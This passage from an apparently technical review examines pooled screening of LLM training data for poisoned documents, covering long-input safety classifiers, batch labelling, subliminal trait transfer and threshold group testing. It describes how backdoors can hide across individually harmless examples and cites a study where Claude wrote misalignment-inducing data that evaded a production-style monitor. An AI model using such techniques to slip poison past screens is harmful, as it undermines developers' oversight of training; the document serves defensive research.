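These studies measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and did not search for rare positives. A model could miss every poisoned document and still have high average accuracy, because at a prevalence of 1 in a million those misses would lower accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points.

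## Experiments that put many texts into one input

A developer who rents a commercial model usually cannot merge features inside it, but can paste many texts into a single input. The developer can then ask for one verdict on the whole pool, as Dorfman proposed for a mixture of sera, or for a separate label on each text (itemised batching). In experiments, single verdicts on very long inputs missed most of the bad texts, while itemised batches of up to 100 short texts often lost very little accuracy. The experiments also used different models, texts and measures, so the form of the question is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

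### One verdict on a long input

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured how well safety classifiers find a short unsafe text inside a long harmless one. These classifiers are language models trained, mostly on short texts, to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. The study tested 13 open models with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. Two of them have both a strict and a lenient setting, which makes 15 classifiers in all.

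Chen and colleagues took safe and unsafe texts from 17 existing collections. For padding, they used passages from English Wikipedia, after removing any that at least one of several classifiers flagged as unsafe. They surrounded each text with these passages until the input reached a set length between 256 and 32,768 words. The classifier being tested then assigned one label to the whole input, much as it would to a pool with one bad member.

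In their strict settings, the 13 models flagged on average 76% of the unsafe inputs at 256 words and 25% at 32,768 words. Their false alarm rate on safe inputs was about 14% at both lengths, so at the longest length they flagged unsafe inputs less than twice as often as safe ones.

Longer inputs might be harder to classify even without dilution. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues filled inputs of the same lengths with copies of the unsafe text instead of Wikipedia passages. Average recall fell from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 percentage points. The loss with Wikipedia passages was 51 points, so most of it comes from dilution. The comparison may understate the effect of length, though, because hundreds of copies give a classifier more chances to detect the text.

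The averages hide large differences between classifiers.

| Classifier | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words | False alarms at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 20% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 22% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88% | 63% | 45% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 26% | 15% | 2% |
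| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 43% |

PolyGuard and WildGuard performed about equally well on short inputs, but at 4,096 words PolyGuard found 87% of the unsafe texts and WildGuard found 14%. A developer therefore cannot predict a model's sensitivity on pooled inputs from its results on single documents. The largest model held up best, but size alone does not explain the differences, since the 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard4 fell from 56% to 7%. WildGuard's many false alarms at the longest length came mainly from unreadable output, which Chen and colleagues counted as a wrong answer.

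Recall also fell steadily as the unsafe share of the input shrank. The classifiers caught 74% of unsafe prompts and 84% of unsafe replies when the unsafe text made up at least half of the words, but 32% and 34% when it made up less than 0.5%. A 100-word text makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input, about the same share as one document in a pool of 330 equally long ones.

Recall also fell when the surrounding text came from sources other than Wikipedia. For six of the classifiers, it fell by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text. Surrounding text on the same subject as the unsafe text raised recall by 2 to 4 points compared with random passages. Related documents therefore seem to make detection slightly easier when texts are joined, although they could hide a bad document when features are averaged.

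Most of the unsafe texts were requests for harmful help, abusive messages or harmful replies. They resemble hazardous examples more than backdoored ones, which may look harmless to anyone who does not know the trigger. The classifiers are also small compared with the expensive models for which pooling would be attractive. The experiment still provides the closest available measurement of Se(*k*) for joined text.

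### How the unsafe text loses attention

A classifier of this kind makes its prediction at the last token of the input, which draws on all the earlier tokens through attention weights that sum to 1. In the six models Chen and colleagues examined, the weight on the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew 128-fold. The models evidently gave the unsafe text more weight per token than the rest, but not enough to offset the added words.

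As the weight fell, the gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also fell, and more verdicts flipped to safe. Across 48 combinations of model and length, the weight, the score gap and the recall remained positively correlated (0.56 to 0.83) after Chen and colleagues corrected for length.

Correlations cannot establish the cause, so the researchers also hid parts of the inputs. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding everything except the unsafe text raised recall from 48% to 70%. When the researchers instead showed only an equally long piece of the surrounding text, the models still flagged 24% of the inputs. The models therefore probably flagged some of the original 48% because of something other than the unsafe text.

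Another test changed the 5% of attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute their own weights) that focused most consistently on unsafe text. Multiplying the weight these heads gave that text by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Hiding the other text raised recall by 22 points, so these heads can account for only part of the lost recall.

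### Cutting the input into pieces

Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by cutting each input into pieces, classifying each piece, and labeling the whole input unsafe if any piece was classified as unsafe. The table shows averages for six classifiers on inputs of 32,768 words. F1 combines recall and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe) and is high only if both are.

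| Length of each piece | Verdicts per input | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 512 words | 64 | 78% | 35% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78% | 45% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77% | 58% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76% | 75% |

A developer who cuts a pool of documents back into pieces gives up pooling. If the documents are about 500 words long, producing 64 verdicts per input is the same as testing each document separately. The version that Chen and colleagues recommend also reads the whole input once before cutting it up, and processes up to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading.

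The extra false alarms barely lower F1 because 58% of the inputs in this test were unsafe. They would matter much more in a corpus where almost every pool is clean. The rates for 512-word pieces imply that each additional piece of harmless text had roughly a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm, even though earlier filtering had removed the suspicious passages. Ordinary web pages would probably cause more false alarms.

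### Naming the harmful sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, used itemised batching, giving a model a numbered list of sentences and asking for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current large model would do.

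To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Both recall and precision fell as the list grew, for all three models. Yet the number of sentences a model flagged stayed close to the true number of harmful ones. They suggest that a list provides enough information to estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not enough to identify which ones.

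Putting sentences in lists also reduced false alarms. When Llama-3 judged the hate speech collection one sentence at a time, it caught 89% of the hate speech but flagged 71% of all sentences, although only 38% were hateful. In lists it flagged far fewer sentences, but its recall was also lower. For two of the three collections, lists with 5% to 10% harmful sentences gave slightly better overall scores than single sentences did, because the drop in false alarms outweighed the extra misses. The best overall balance came when about a quarter of the list was harmful. At least one sentence in 20 was harmful in every list, so harmful sentences were far more common than poison is in training data.

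Harm expressed indirectly was harder to find than open abuse, both in single sentences and in lists. When given single sentences, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of the openly offensive ones and 59% of those where the offence was implied. This resembles the medical results, where dilution mainly affected weak positives.

### Position in the pool

The position of a bad text in the input also affects whether a model finds it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, classifiers found unsafe texts more often at the very beginning or end than in between. For unsafe prompts, this advantage grew from 7 points in inputs of 256 words to 31 points in inputs of 16,384 words. At 32,768 words, the end position lost much of its advantage.

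*General Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for more recent models. In a question-answering test with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev (a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers) were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the input.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a different order. Their models usually did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last, though Mistral did slightly better with them in the middle third for two of the collections. The results could both be right, because a text at the very end of an input is in a better position than one elsewhere in the last third.

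Se(*k*) is therefore an average over positions, and screening may be much less sensitive than average to documents in the middle of a pool. An attacker who could predict the order might exploit this, but random shuffling prevents it. Reading the corpus a second time in a new order would even out the positions but double the compute. Planted positives should also appear at many positions, since a test that always puts them first would overestimate the sensitivity.

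### Batches that lose little accuracy

Social scientists have tested itemised batching mainly as a way to save money. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000. The models had to label every tweet, for example as relevant or irrelevant to the subject. Six of the eight stayed within 2 percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100, while token costs fell by more than 80%.

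The models differed more with larger batches. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets per batch. The Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points at that size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes, partly because they often returned output that a program could not read.

Other studies also found that moderate batches can do as well as single texts or better. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort titles of US congressional bills into policy topics. In more than half of the prompt designs, a larger batch was more accurate than a single title per prompt. Accuracy fell markedly only with 1,000 titles, mainly for GPT-4o. *SCBO* (2026) groups related survey questions and reports that accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose up to batches of about 8 to 16, then levelled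 off or fell slightly. Seeing neighbouring items can help a model tell where one category ends and another begins.

Accuracy can also fall with far fewer items. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023), which introduced the technique, found a clear drop on four of five tasks with only six items per batch, using a model that is now very old. The loss was larger when the items were longer. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) tested three open Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was stable in batches of fewer than about 16 news items or 8 mathematics problems, but fell sharply in larger batches, especially for the smallest model.

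In the news task, a developer gains little from going beyond a moderate batch size. The shared instructions made up 59.5% of the cost of a single call. If a pool costs *F* + *kc*, as assumed earlier, batching can save at most 59.5%, and batches of 16 already save about 56%.

### Output that a program cannot read

With itemised batching, the model may skip an item, return too many labels or break the required format, failures that a yes-or-no verdict largely avoids. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran 34 political science tasks on five open models with ten items per prompt. Average F1 changed by between −0.025 and +0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, even counting unusable answers as errors. But on one task Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items, and on another Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 51%. In a separate check, the much stronger gpt-5.5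 failed on 68% of the items in that second task.

Missing predictions can cancel the saving from a larger batch. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) reports an F1 of 82% to 83% at every batch size from 10 to 50, but the share of items without a prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. The full run cost $3.70 in batches of 40 and $3.40 in batches of 50. Divided by the share of items that received a label, these costs become about $4.00 and $5.80, so batches of 50 cost more per usable label.

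The developer can at least see these failures and resubmit the documents in smaller pools, but gets no such warning when the model labels a poisoned document as clean.

### Recall of a less common class

Accuracy on tweets is a poor guide to how well a model detects rare positives. In the relevance task used by Pipal and colleagues, 59% of the tweets were relevant, so a loss of 2 points in accuracy could mean that recall fell by 3.4 points, that the false alarm rate rose by 4.9 points, or a mixture of the two. In a clean corpus of 100 million documents, a rise of 4.9 points would mean 4.9 million more false alarms. A batch of 100 tweets also contains about 59 positives, which gives the model many examples of the target class.

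The best evidence on a less common class comes from medicine. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, gave four models the titles and abstracts of 790 papers, of which 93 (11.8%) belonged in a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. The models labelled each paper and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers ran each model ten times at every batch size.

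Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 99% of the relevant papers in all batches smaller than the full set, and 98% when given all 790 at once. GPT-5 found 95% when given papers one at a time and 97% to 99% in batches of up to 200, but returned no usable output in batches of 400. GPT-5 mini found 99% in batches of 100, 88% in batches of 200 and 48% in batches of 400. In batches of 100, the four models wrongly included between 2% and 7% of the irrelevant papers.

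These results show that a strong model can pick out many relevant abstracts from a very long input, with no visible dilution. They are weaker evidence that a model can find one bad document in a pool. A batch of 100 contained about 12 relevant papers on average, and the models were instructed to include any further publication from a study they had already included, so one relevant paper could help them find another. The papers were also in the same order in every run, so the ten repeats do not show how much the result depends on which papers share a batch.

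Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, looked at individual decisions instead of totals. They used LLMs to screen papers for five software engineering reviews, in which 2.9% to 53% of the papers were relevant. Moving from single papers to batches of 20 changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

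Overall scores hid many of the errors that batching introduced. In one review with 71 relevant papers, batching raised Llama's score. The published counts imply that it found 29 relevant papers that it had missed when screening papers one at a time, but lost 13 that it had found and added 72 irrelevant ones. In a similar case, a developer screening training data who compared only the number of bad documents found would see a gain of 16 and overlook the 13 new misses.

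The changes in Llama's decisions also depended on prevalence. In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of the papers were relevant, batching raised the share it included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the review where 53% were relevant, batching lowered that share by 25 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may shift the share it includes in each batch towards the middle, though their experiment cannot confirm this. If it did the same when screening training data, where nearly every pool is clean, it would tend to flag harmless examples. GPT-5-mini showed no consistent shift in the low-prevalence reviews.

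Telling the model how rare the positives are may not help. When Hida and colleagues added the true prevalence to the batched prompt, none of Llama's 6,642 decisions changed.

### Why the results differ

LongGuard shows a large loss and the batching studies usually do not, plausibly because the form of the answer differs. A classifier that gives one verdict has to condense the whole input into a single decision. A model that labels each text can attend to text 57 when it writes label 57, so the other texts interfere less. In a control experiment that fits this explanation, Pipal and colleagues added several thousand tokens of background text to prompts with 25 tweets, and accuracy did not fall.

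This explanation would also account for the losses that Ghorbanpour and Fraser found with numbered lists, because their models wrote only the numbers of the harmful sentences and so did not have to consider each sentence in turn. But their models were also the weakest in any of the batching studies from 2025 and 2026, which could explain the losses equally well. None of these studies tested the same model on the same texts in both forms, so the effect of the form is still a guess.

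Pipal and colleagues found that performance differed more between models at a given batch size than between batch sizes for a given model. GPT-5 mini's performance fell sharply somewhere between 100 and 400 items per batch in two studies, one using tweets and the other much longer abstracts. For that model, the number of items seems to matter more than the number of words, although the two studies used different reasoning settings.

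Text length and task difficulty also matter. A hundred tweets fit in a few thousand tokens, while a hundred average web pages take up 250,000. Sorting a tweet by subject is also easier than recognising a poisoned document written to look ordinary. The encouraging results therefore apply most directly to short texts with obvious signals, such as posts being screened for open instructions for violence. For long documents with subtle poison, LongGuard's results are a more conservative guide, even though its classifiers are weaker.

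### Dorfman's second stage with itemised labels

Itemised batching removes the need for Dorfman's second stage, which retests every document in a flagged pool, because the model's output already identifies the suspicious documents. The developer can delete them at once or retest only those, so false alarms lead to much less retesting. Suppose a developer screens 100 million documents, nearly all of them clean, in pools of 100, and each clean document independently has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm. These false alarms would lead to about 1 million retests under Dorfman's method, but at most about 10,000 under itemised batching.

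- With one verdict per pool, about 1% of the million pools test positive, and the developer retests about 1 million documents.
- With itemised labels, the model names about 10,000 documents, and the developer retests only those.

If the chance were 1% per document, the numbers would be 63 million and 1 million. As calculated earlier, false alarms at that rate limit the best pool size to 11 when the classifier gives one verdict per pool. With itemised labels, a larger pool causes no extra retests, so the pool can grow until sensitivity falls too far, the output becomes unreadable or the fixed cost per document is already low enough.

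Retesting the named documents is still a useful check. But if a named document is clean, the model may have noticed a real problem in the pool and given the wrong number, an error that the lists in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study make plausible. Retesting the whole pool in such cases would catch the mistake, but it would also bring back most of the retests, because nearly all named documents are false alarms when poison is very rare. A developer could use planted positives to measure how often the model names the wrong document and decide whether this precaution is worth the extra retests.

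At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, writing a five-token label for every document adds $0.0001 per document. That is a quarter of the cost of reading a 100-token post but only 1% of the cost of reading an average web page. Asking the model to list only the numbers of the bad documents avoids nearly all of this cost, but the model may then read the clean ones less carefully. A developer should therefore measure sensitivity with both formats before choosing the cheaper one.

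### Tests of late-2026 models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how often the newest large models find one harmful document among hundreds of harmless ones. Related tests suggest they would do much better than the small classifiers in LongGuard. The programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test of retrieval from long inputs at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. However, the prompt in a retrieval test specifies what to find, while a screener may have only a general description of harmful content.

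Other tests show that a model can read a long input well without judging all of it well. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the easier tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

OOLONG-synth comes closer to a pooled verdict. It joins many small classification tasks into one long document, with questions about the whole set, so the model has to classify the items and then combine the results. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have not yet mastered it. A model trained to split the document into parts and combine the results still made more errors on longer documents, because mistakes in labelling items and in merging the labels added up. Deciding whether a pool contains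 any bad document is easier than counting items of a kind, since the model only needs to detect one correctly. But if the pool contains only one poisoned document, the model will miss it if it mislabels that document.

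## Poison that shows only across examples, and pools tested by training a model

Dorfman's second stage assumes that a bad pool contains at least one item that is bad on its own. This holds for infected blood but may not hold for training data, because a model learns from patterns across many examples, and an attacker can spread a pattern over documents that are each harmless.

### A pattern that no single example contains

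Suppose a prankster adds 40 recipes to a corpus of a million, each with a cook named Marta and a dish that contains pears. Many cooks have that name and many dishes contain pears, so a single recipe contains nothing for a classifier to flag. A model trained on all 40 might still learn to suggest pears whenever a user mentions Marta. The name is then the trigger, and the backdoor is its correlation with pears.

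If all 40 recipes were in one pool of 100, a good classifier might detect the coincidence and flag the pool. The developer would then retest the 100 recipes one at a time, all would pass, and the Dorfman procedure would return them to the corpus. The OR rule fails here because the pool is positive although each member is negative. If each of the 40 is instead counted as poisoned because of who planted it, the OR rule holds, but Se(1) is close to zero and the retest still clears them.

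Deleting the flagged pool would remove the pattern, but it would also discard clean documents, in the numbers calculated earlier. Deleting only the flagged pools whose members all pass retesting would hardly be more selective. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a million clean pools produce 10,000 false alarms, and in many of those pools every member would also pass. It might help more to find out what triggered the classifier, since the developer could then search the whole corpus for Marta and pears.

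The pattern also has to appear within a single pool. If the developer fills pools of 100 at random, the chance that any two of the 40 recipes share a pool is only about 7%. For 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, the chance is about 2%. Sorting the recipes by cook would bring all 40 together, but the developer would have to guess that the cook's name matters.

### Data that looks clean even in bulk

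A person who saw Marta's recipes side by side would notice the pears. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where comparing examples does not help. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list with a visible connection to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student, which started from the same weights as the teacher, also came to prefer owls.

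*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues then tried to find the trait in the data in two ways. They asked other language models to judge the data, and they put hundreds or thousands of examples into a single prompt. Neither method identified the trait. The long prompt was in effect a very large pool in which every member was positive, so dilution cannot explain why it failed.

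The effect depends on the two models sharing a starting point. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases instead of numbers. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

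The evidence that traits transfer between different models is mixed, so this problem is more likely to come from text written by a developer's own earlier models than from a stranger's web page. The developer usually knows which model wrote such text and can test that model directly for unwanted traits.

Data can also pass a screen because somebody has optimised it to do so. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training examples meant to make a small research model misaligned, so that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The examples also had to get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic runs in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and the monitor is one of several defences, so the result is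 weak evidence of how often an outside attacker would succeed. It more strongly supports including such data among the planted positives.

### Averaging a whole data set

A developer can also run the data through the model before training the model on it. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averaged the model's internal features over a data set, added that average to the model's features while it answered test questions, and looked for a change in its answers. This method pools examples by averaging them, with the whole data set as one pool.

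Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B with data that carried hidden preferences. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found no sign of any of them. Adding the averaged features raised the share of answers naming the panda as favourite animal from 13.4% to 25.8%, close to the 30% reached after training. For Ronald Reagan, the method predicted 22%, far below the 98.4% after training. For New York, it predicted a rise, but training made the preference almost disappear. Wang and colleagues reported the best result from a range of strengths for the added features, and the best strength is harder to choose when the effect of training is unknown.

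Hadley and Gultepe found much less when they compared average features over 512 examples from biased and unbiased teachers, using two smaller models. They saw no trace of the bias in the features. The average gradient, the direction in which training would push the features, pointed partly towards the hidden animal, but only when they had biased the teacher by altering its internal features. When they had biased it with a written instruction, they found nothing useful in the gradients either. The two studies used different models and different tests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

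Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instead search for a written instruction that would explain the whole data set. In the standard setting, their method reliably found one that named the teacher's trait. A developer could read such an instruction without already knowing what to look for.

None of this work has yet involved searching for rare poison. Wang and colleagues averaged over data sets made up entirely of biased examples, and they expect mixtures with normal data to be harder. If one example in a million carried the bias, its weight in the average would be one millionth.

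### Clean data that strengthens poison

In the detectors described so far, clean documents usually make a bad one harder to find. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean documents strengthen a bad one's effect in training.

In the simplest case, the teacher was a Qwen3-8B model with an instruction to answer in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned the name Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the instruction, for requests that mentioned another name or no name. A student trained on both sets answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

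They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when none or all were poisoned.

Their explanation is that the student has to work out what the trait goes with. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, and the student tends to attribute the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a small regression model. With *x* poisoned and *y* clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

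1 / (1 + *B*/*x* + *B*/(*A* + *qy*)),

where *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. *A* and *B* describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and *q* equal to 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones. They chose these values for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 0% and 72% is no test of the theory.

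The effect also appeared when the poisoned answers were old-fashioned bird names, and in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it does not depend on hidden signals in number lists. In an experiment on misaligned behaviour, the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% with poisoned data alone to 15.7% when the poisoned data was mixed with clean data. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none.

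Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. Once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, more clean data lowered the German rate again. A prevalence of 1 in a million would usually be in that range, so these experiments give no reason to expect poison in a web corpus to grow stronger as the corpus grows.

They matter more for a developer who sets aside a suspicious batch and trains a small model on it to see how the model behaves. That model could behave well even if the batch could still plant a backdoor when returned to similar clean data. A safer test would mix the batch with clean examples of the same kind before training.

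### Training a model on each pool

In a different sort of pooled testing, the pool is a subset of the training data, the test is training a model on it, and the result is how that model behaves. This can detect poison that no reader would recognise. But the developer has to look for the right behaviour, and a backdoor stays hidden if they never enter the trigger.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, used this approach to trace a known error to its source. They started from an input that a poisoned model got wrong. They drew many random subsets of the training data, trained a model on each, and recorded how strongly each model favoured the wrong answer. Every example was in many subsets, as with overlapping pools.

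To find the responsible examples, they fitted a regression with one coefficient β for each training example. Let *y*ₘ be the score of model *m*, and let *x*ₘₙ be a positive number if example *n* was in its subset and a negative number if not. The regression minimises

Σₘ (*y*ₘ − Σₙ βₙ*x*ₘₙ)² + *λ* Σₙ |βₙ|.

The second term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, which suits a problem where only a few examples matter. Lin and colleagues also added dummy examples that were never in any subset. They treated a real example as a suspect only if its coefficient clearly exceeded the coefficients the dummies got by chance.

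The number of models needed grows in proportion to the number of poisoned items, but only with the logarithm of the total number of items. The model counts below follow from the formula and constants that Lin and colleagues report. An item is an image for CIFAR10, a user for the handwriting and product review datasets, and a web source for ImageNet.

| Data | Items | Poisoned | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
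|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small set | 4,960 | 10 | about 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR10 | 49,970 | 20 | about 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 50 | about 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwriting | 3,578 | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR10, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | about 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Product reviews, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | about 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
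| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78.0% |

For the last three rows, Lin and colleagues saved time by fine-tuning the main model on each subset instead of training a new one from scratch. Almost everything the method flagged was poisoned, but it missed more than 40% of the poison in the two large CIFAR10 experiments that trained from scratch.

Testing in levels reduced the number of models to train, just as nested pools reduce the number of verdicts needed. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups and planted 15 poisoned reviewers in two of the groups. With about 1,500 models, they found 60% of the 15 with almost no false accusations, while the version without groups had found none by that point.

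Testing pools by training models is infeasible for a pretraining corpus. With 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, even at the smallest constant in these experiments, the method would require about 54,000 models, each trained on a large share of the corpus.

Egan and colleagues need far fewer models, and they don't need to know what behaviour to look for. They fine-tune one base model separately on several data sets from the same teacher and record how the weights change. The skills learned differ between data sets, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. They estimate the trait's direction as *S*⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1, where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how the changes vary between data sets. Moving a model's weights further in that direction made it mention its hidden favourite animal in answers on other subjects.

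The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to inspect the result. It also relies on every data set carrying the trait, whereas with rare poison, most pools would contain little or none.

### Poison that works only above some number

When the test is training a model, the OR rule can fail even if each poisoned document is openly malicious, because the model may need to see many of them before it learns anything. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 documents but not with 100. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer in German at about 500 poisoned lists. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports a sudden jump at about 250 examples for a trait passed on through numbers, but the experiments used GPT-2, a very old model, and scored its answers with a crude measure of similarity.

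The same thing may also happen in Lin and colleagues' data. With 50 poisoned images in CIFAR10, leaving out a random half of the training set did not change the error. The score climbed from near zero to near one as subsets grew from about 10% to 50% of the data, or from about 5 to 25 poisoned images on average.

Suppose a developer splits a corpus with 250 poisoned documents into 50 random subsets and trains a model on each. The 50 runs together process as much text as one pass over the full corpus. Each subset gets five poisoned documents on average, and all 50 models behave normally. The developer would conclude from the OR rule that the corpus is clean, although nearly every subset contains poison, and would then train the real model on all 250 poisoned documents.

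Only very large subsets would help. The table is based on the assumption that the backdoor takes effect at exactly 150 documents, a number chosen from between Souly and colleagues' two results.

| Share of the corpus in a subset | Poisoned documents, on average | Chance that the model shows the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | practically zero |
| 50% | 125 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 150 | 53% |
| 70% | 175 | 99.98% |

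A single document changes the result only if the subset already contains exactly 149 others. This happens about 5% of the time when each subset holds 60% of the corpus, but essentially never when each holds 2%, so a regression on the 2% subsets would find nothing however many models the developer trained. Lin and colleagues varied the size of their subsets because they could not know beforehand at what size the result would change.

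Dorfman's second stage also fails here, because a model trained on one poisoned document will pass the test. In theory, a developer who already held 149 documents with the same backdoor could add them to every subset, so that one more would make the test positive and the OR rule would hold again. But the developer would have to know the backdoor already, and the threshold would have to be far sharper than any measured so far.

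Testing by training models is more practical when the data comes from a few suppliers. With 20 suppliers, a developer could fine-tune 20 models, each without one supplier's data. If the unwanted behaviour disappears from only one model, the supplier left out of that model is the likely source. But if the 250 documents are spread evenly over all 20 suppliers, each model is still trained on about 237 of them, and all 20 models show the behaviour.

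### Threshold group testing

Mathematicians have studied this problem as threshold group testing, where a test is positive if the pool contains at least γ bad items. A threshold of 1 gives the OR rule. Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds*, credit Peter Damaschke with an early mathematical study. He also allowed for a gap, where a test is always negative with up to ℓ bad items, always positive with at least *u*, and unpredictable in between.

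Damaschke showed that the gap, *g* = *u* − ℓ − 1, makes exact identification impossible with any number of tests, though one can get to within *g* false positives and *g* misses. If we take Souly and colleagues' results as the two limits, ℓ is 100, *u* is 250 and *g* is 149. Even a perfect analysis of the tests could then leave up to 149 poisoned documents in the corpus, which may or may not be enough to install the backdoor.

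The theory is much more encouraging without a gap, and several results appeared in 2026. Tran and colleagues describe two papers on a fixed threshold. In one, van der Hofstad and colleagues work out how many tests a standard random design needs, although their proof for thresholds of 3 or more depends on an unproved conjecture. In the other, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues reach the same number without the conjecture, using a different design and an efficient way to read the results.

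Tran and colleagues let the tester choose a threshold for each test. They prove that if the threshold has no upper limit, the number of tests can approach the minimum possible with yes-or-no tests, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets of bad items. For 250 documents among 155 million, that minimum is about 5,200 tests. Their strategy finds most of the bad items with ordinary tests at a threshold of 1 and uses higher thresholds only for the few that remain. A developer who tests by training a model can't choose the threshold, because it depends on how the model learns, and it may be in the hundreds.

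All three papers assume that tests make no errors and that only the number of bad items in a pool affects the result, a property known as "only defects matter". The second assumption fails in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, where the same 5,000 poisoned lists tested negative alone and positive when mixed with clean ones. A threshold measured with one set of clean data may therefore be wrong for another.

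## Setting the pool size for a corpus, and comparing it with a cheap first filter

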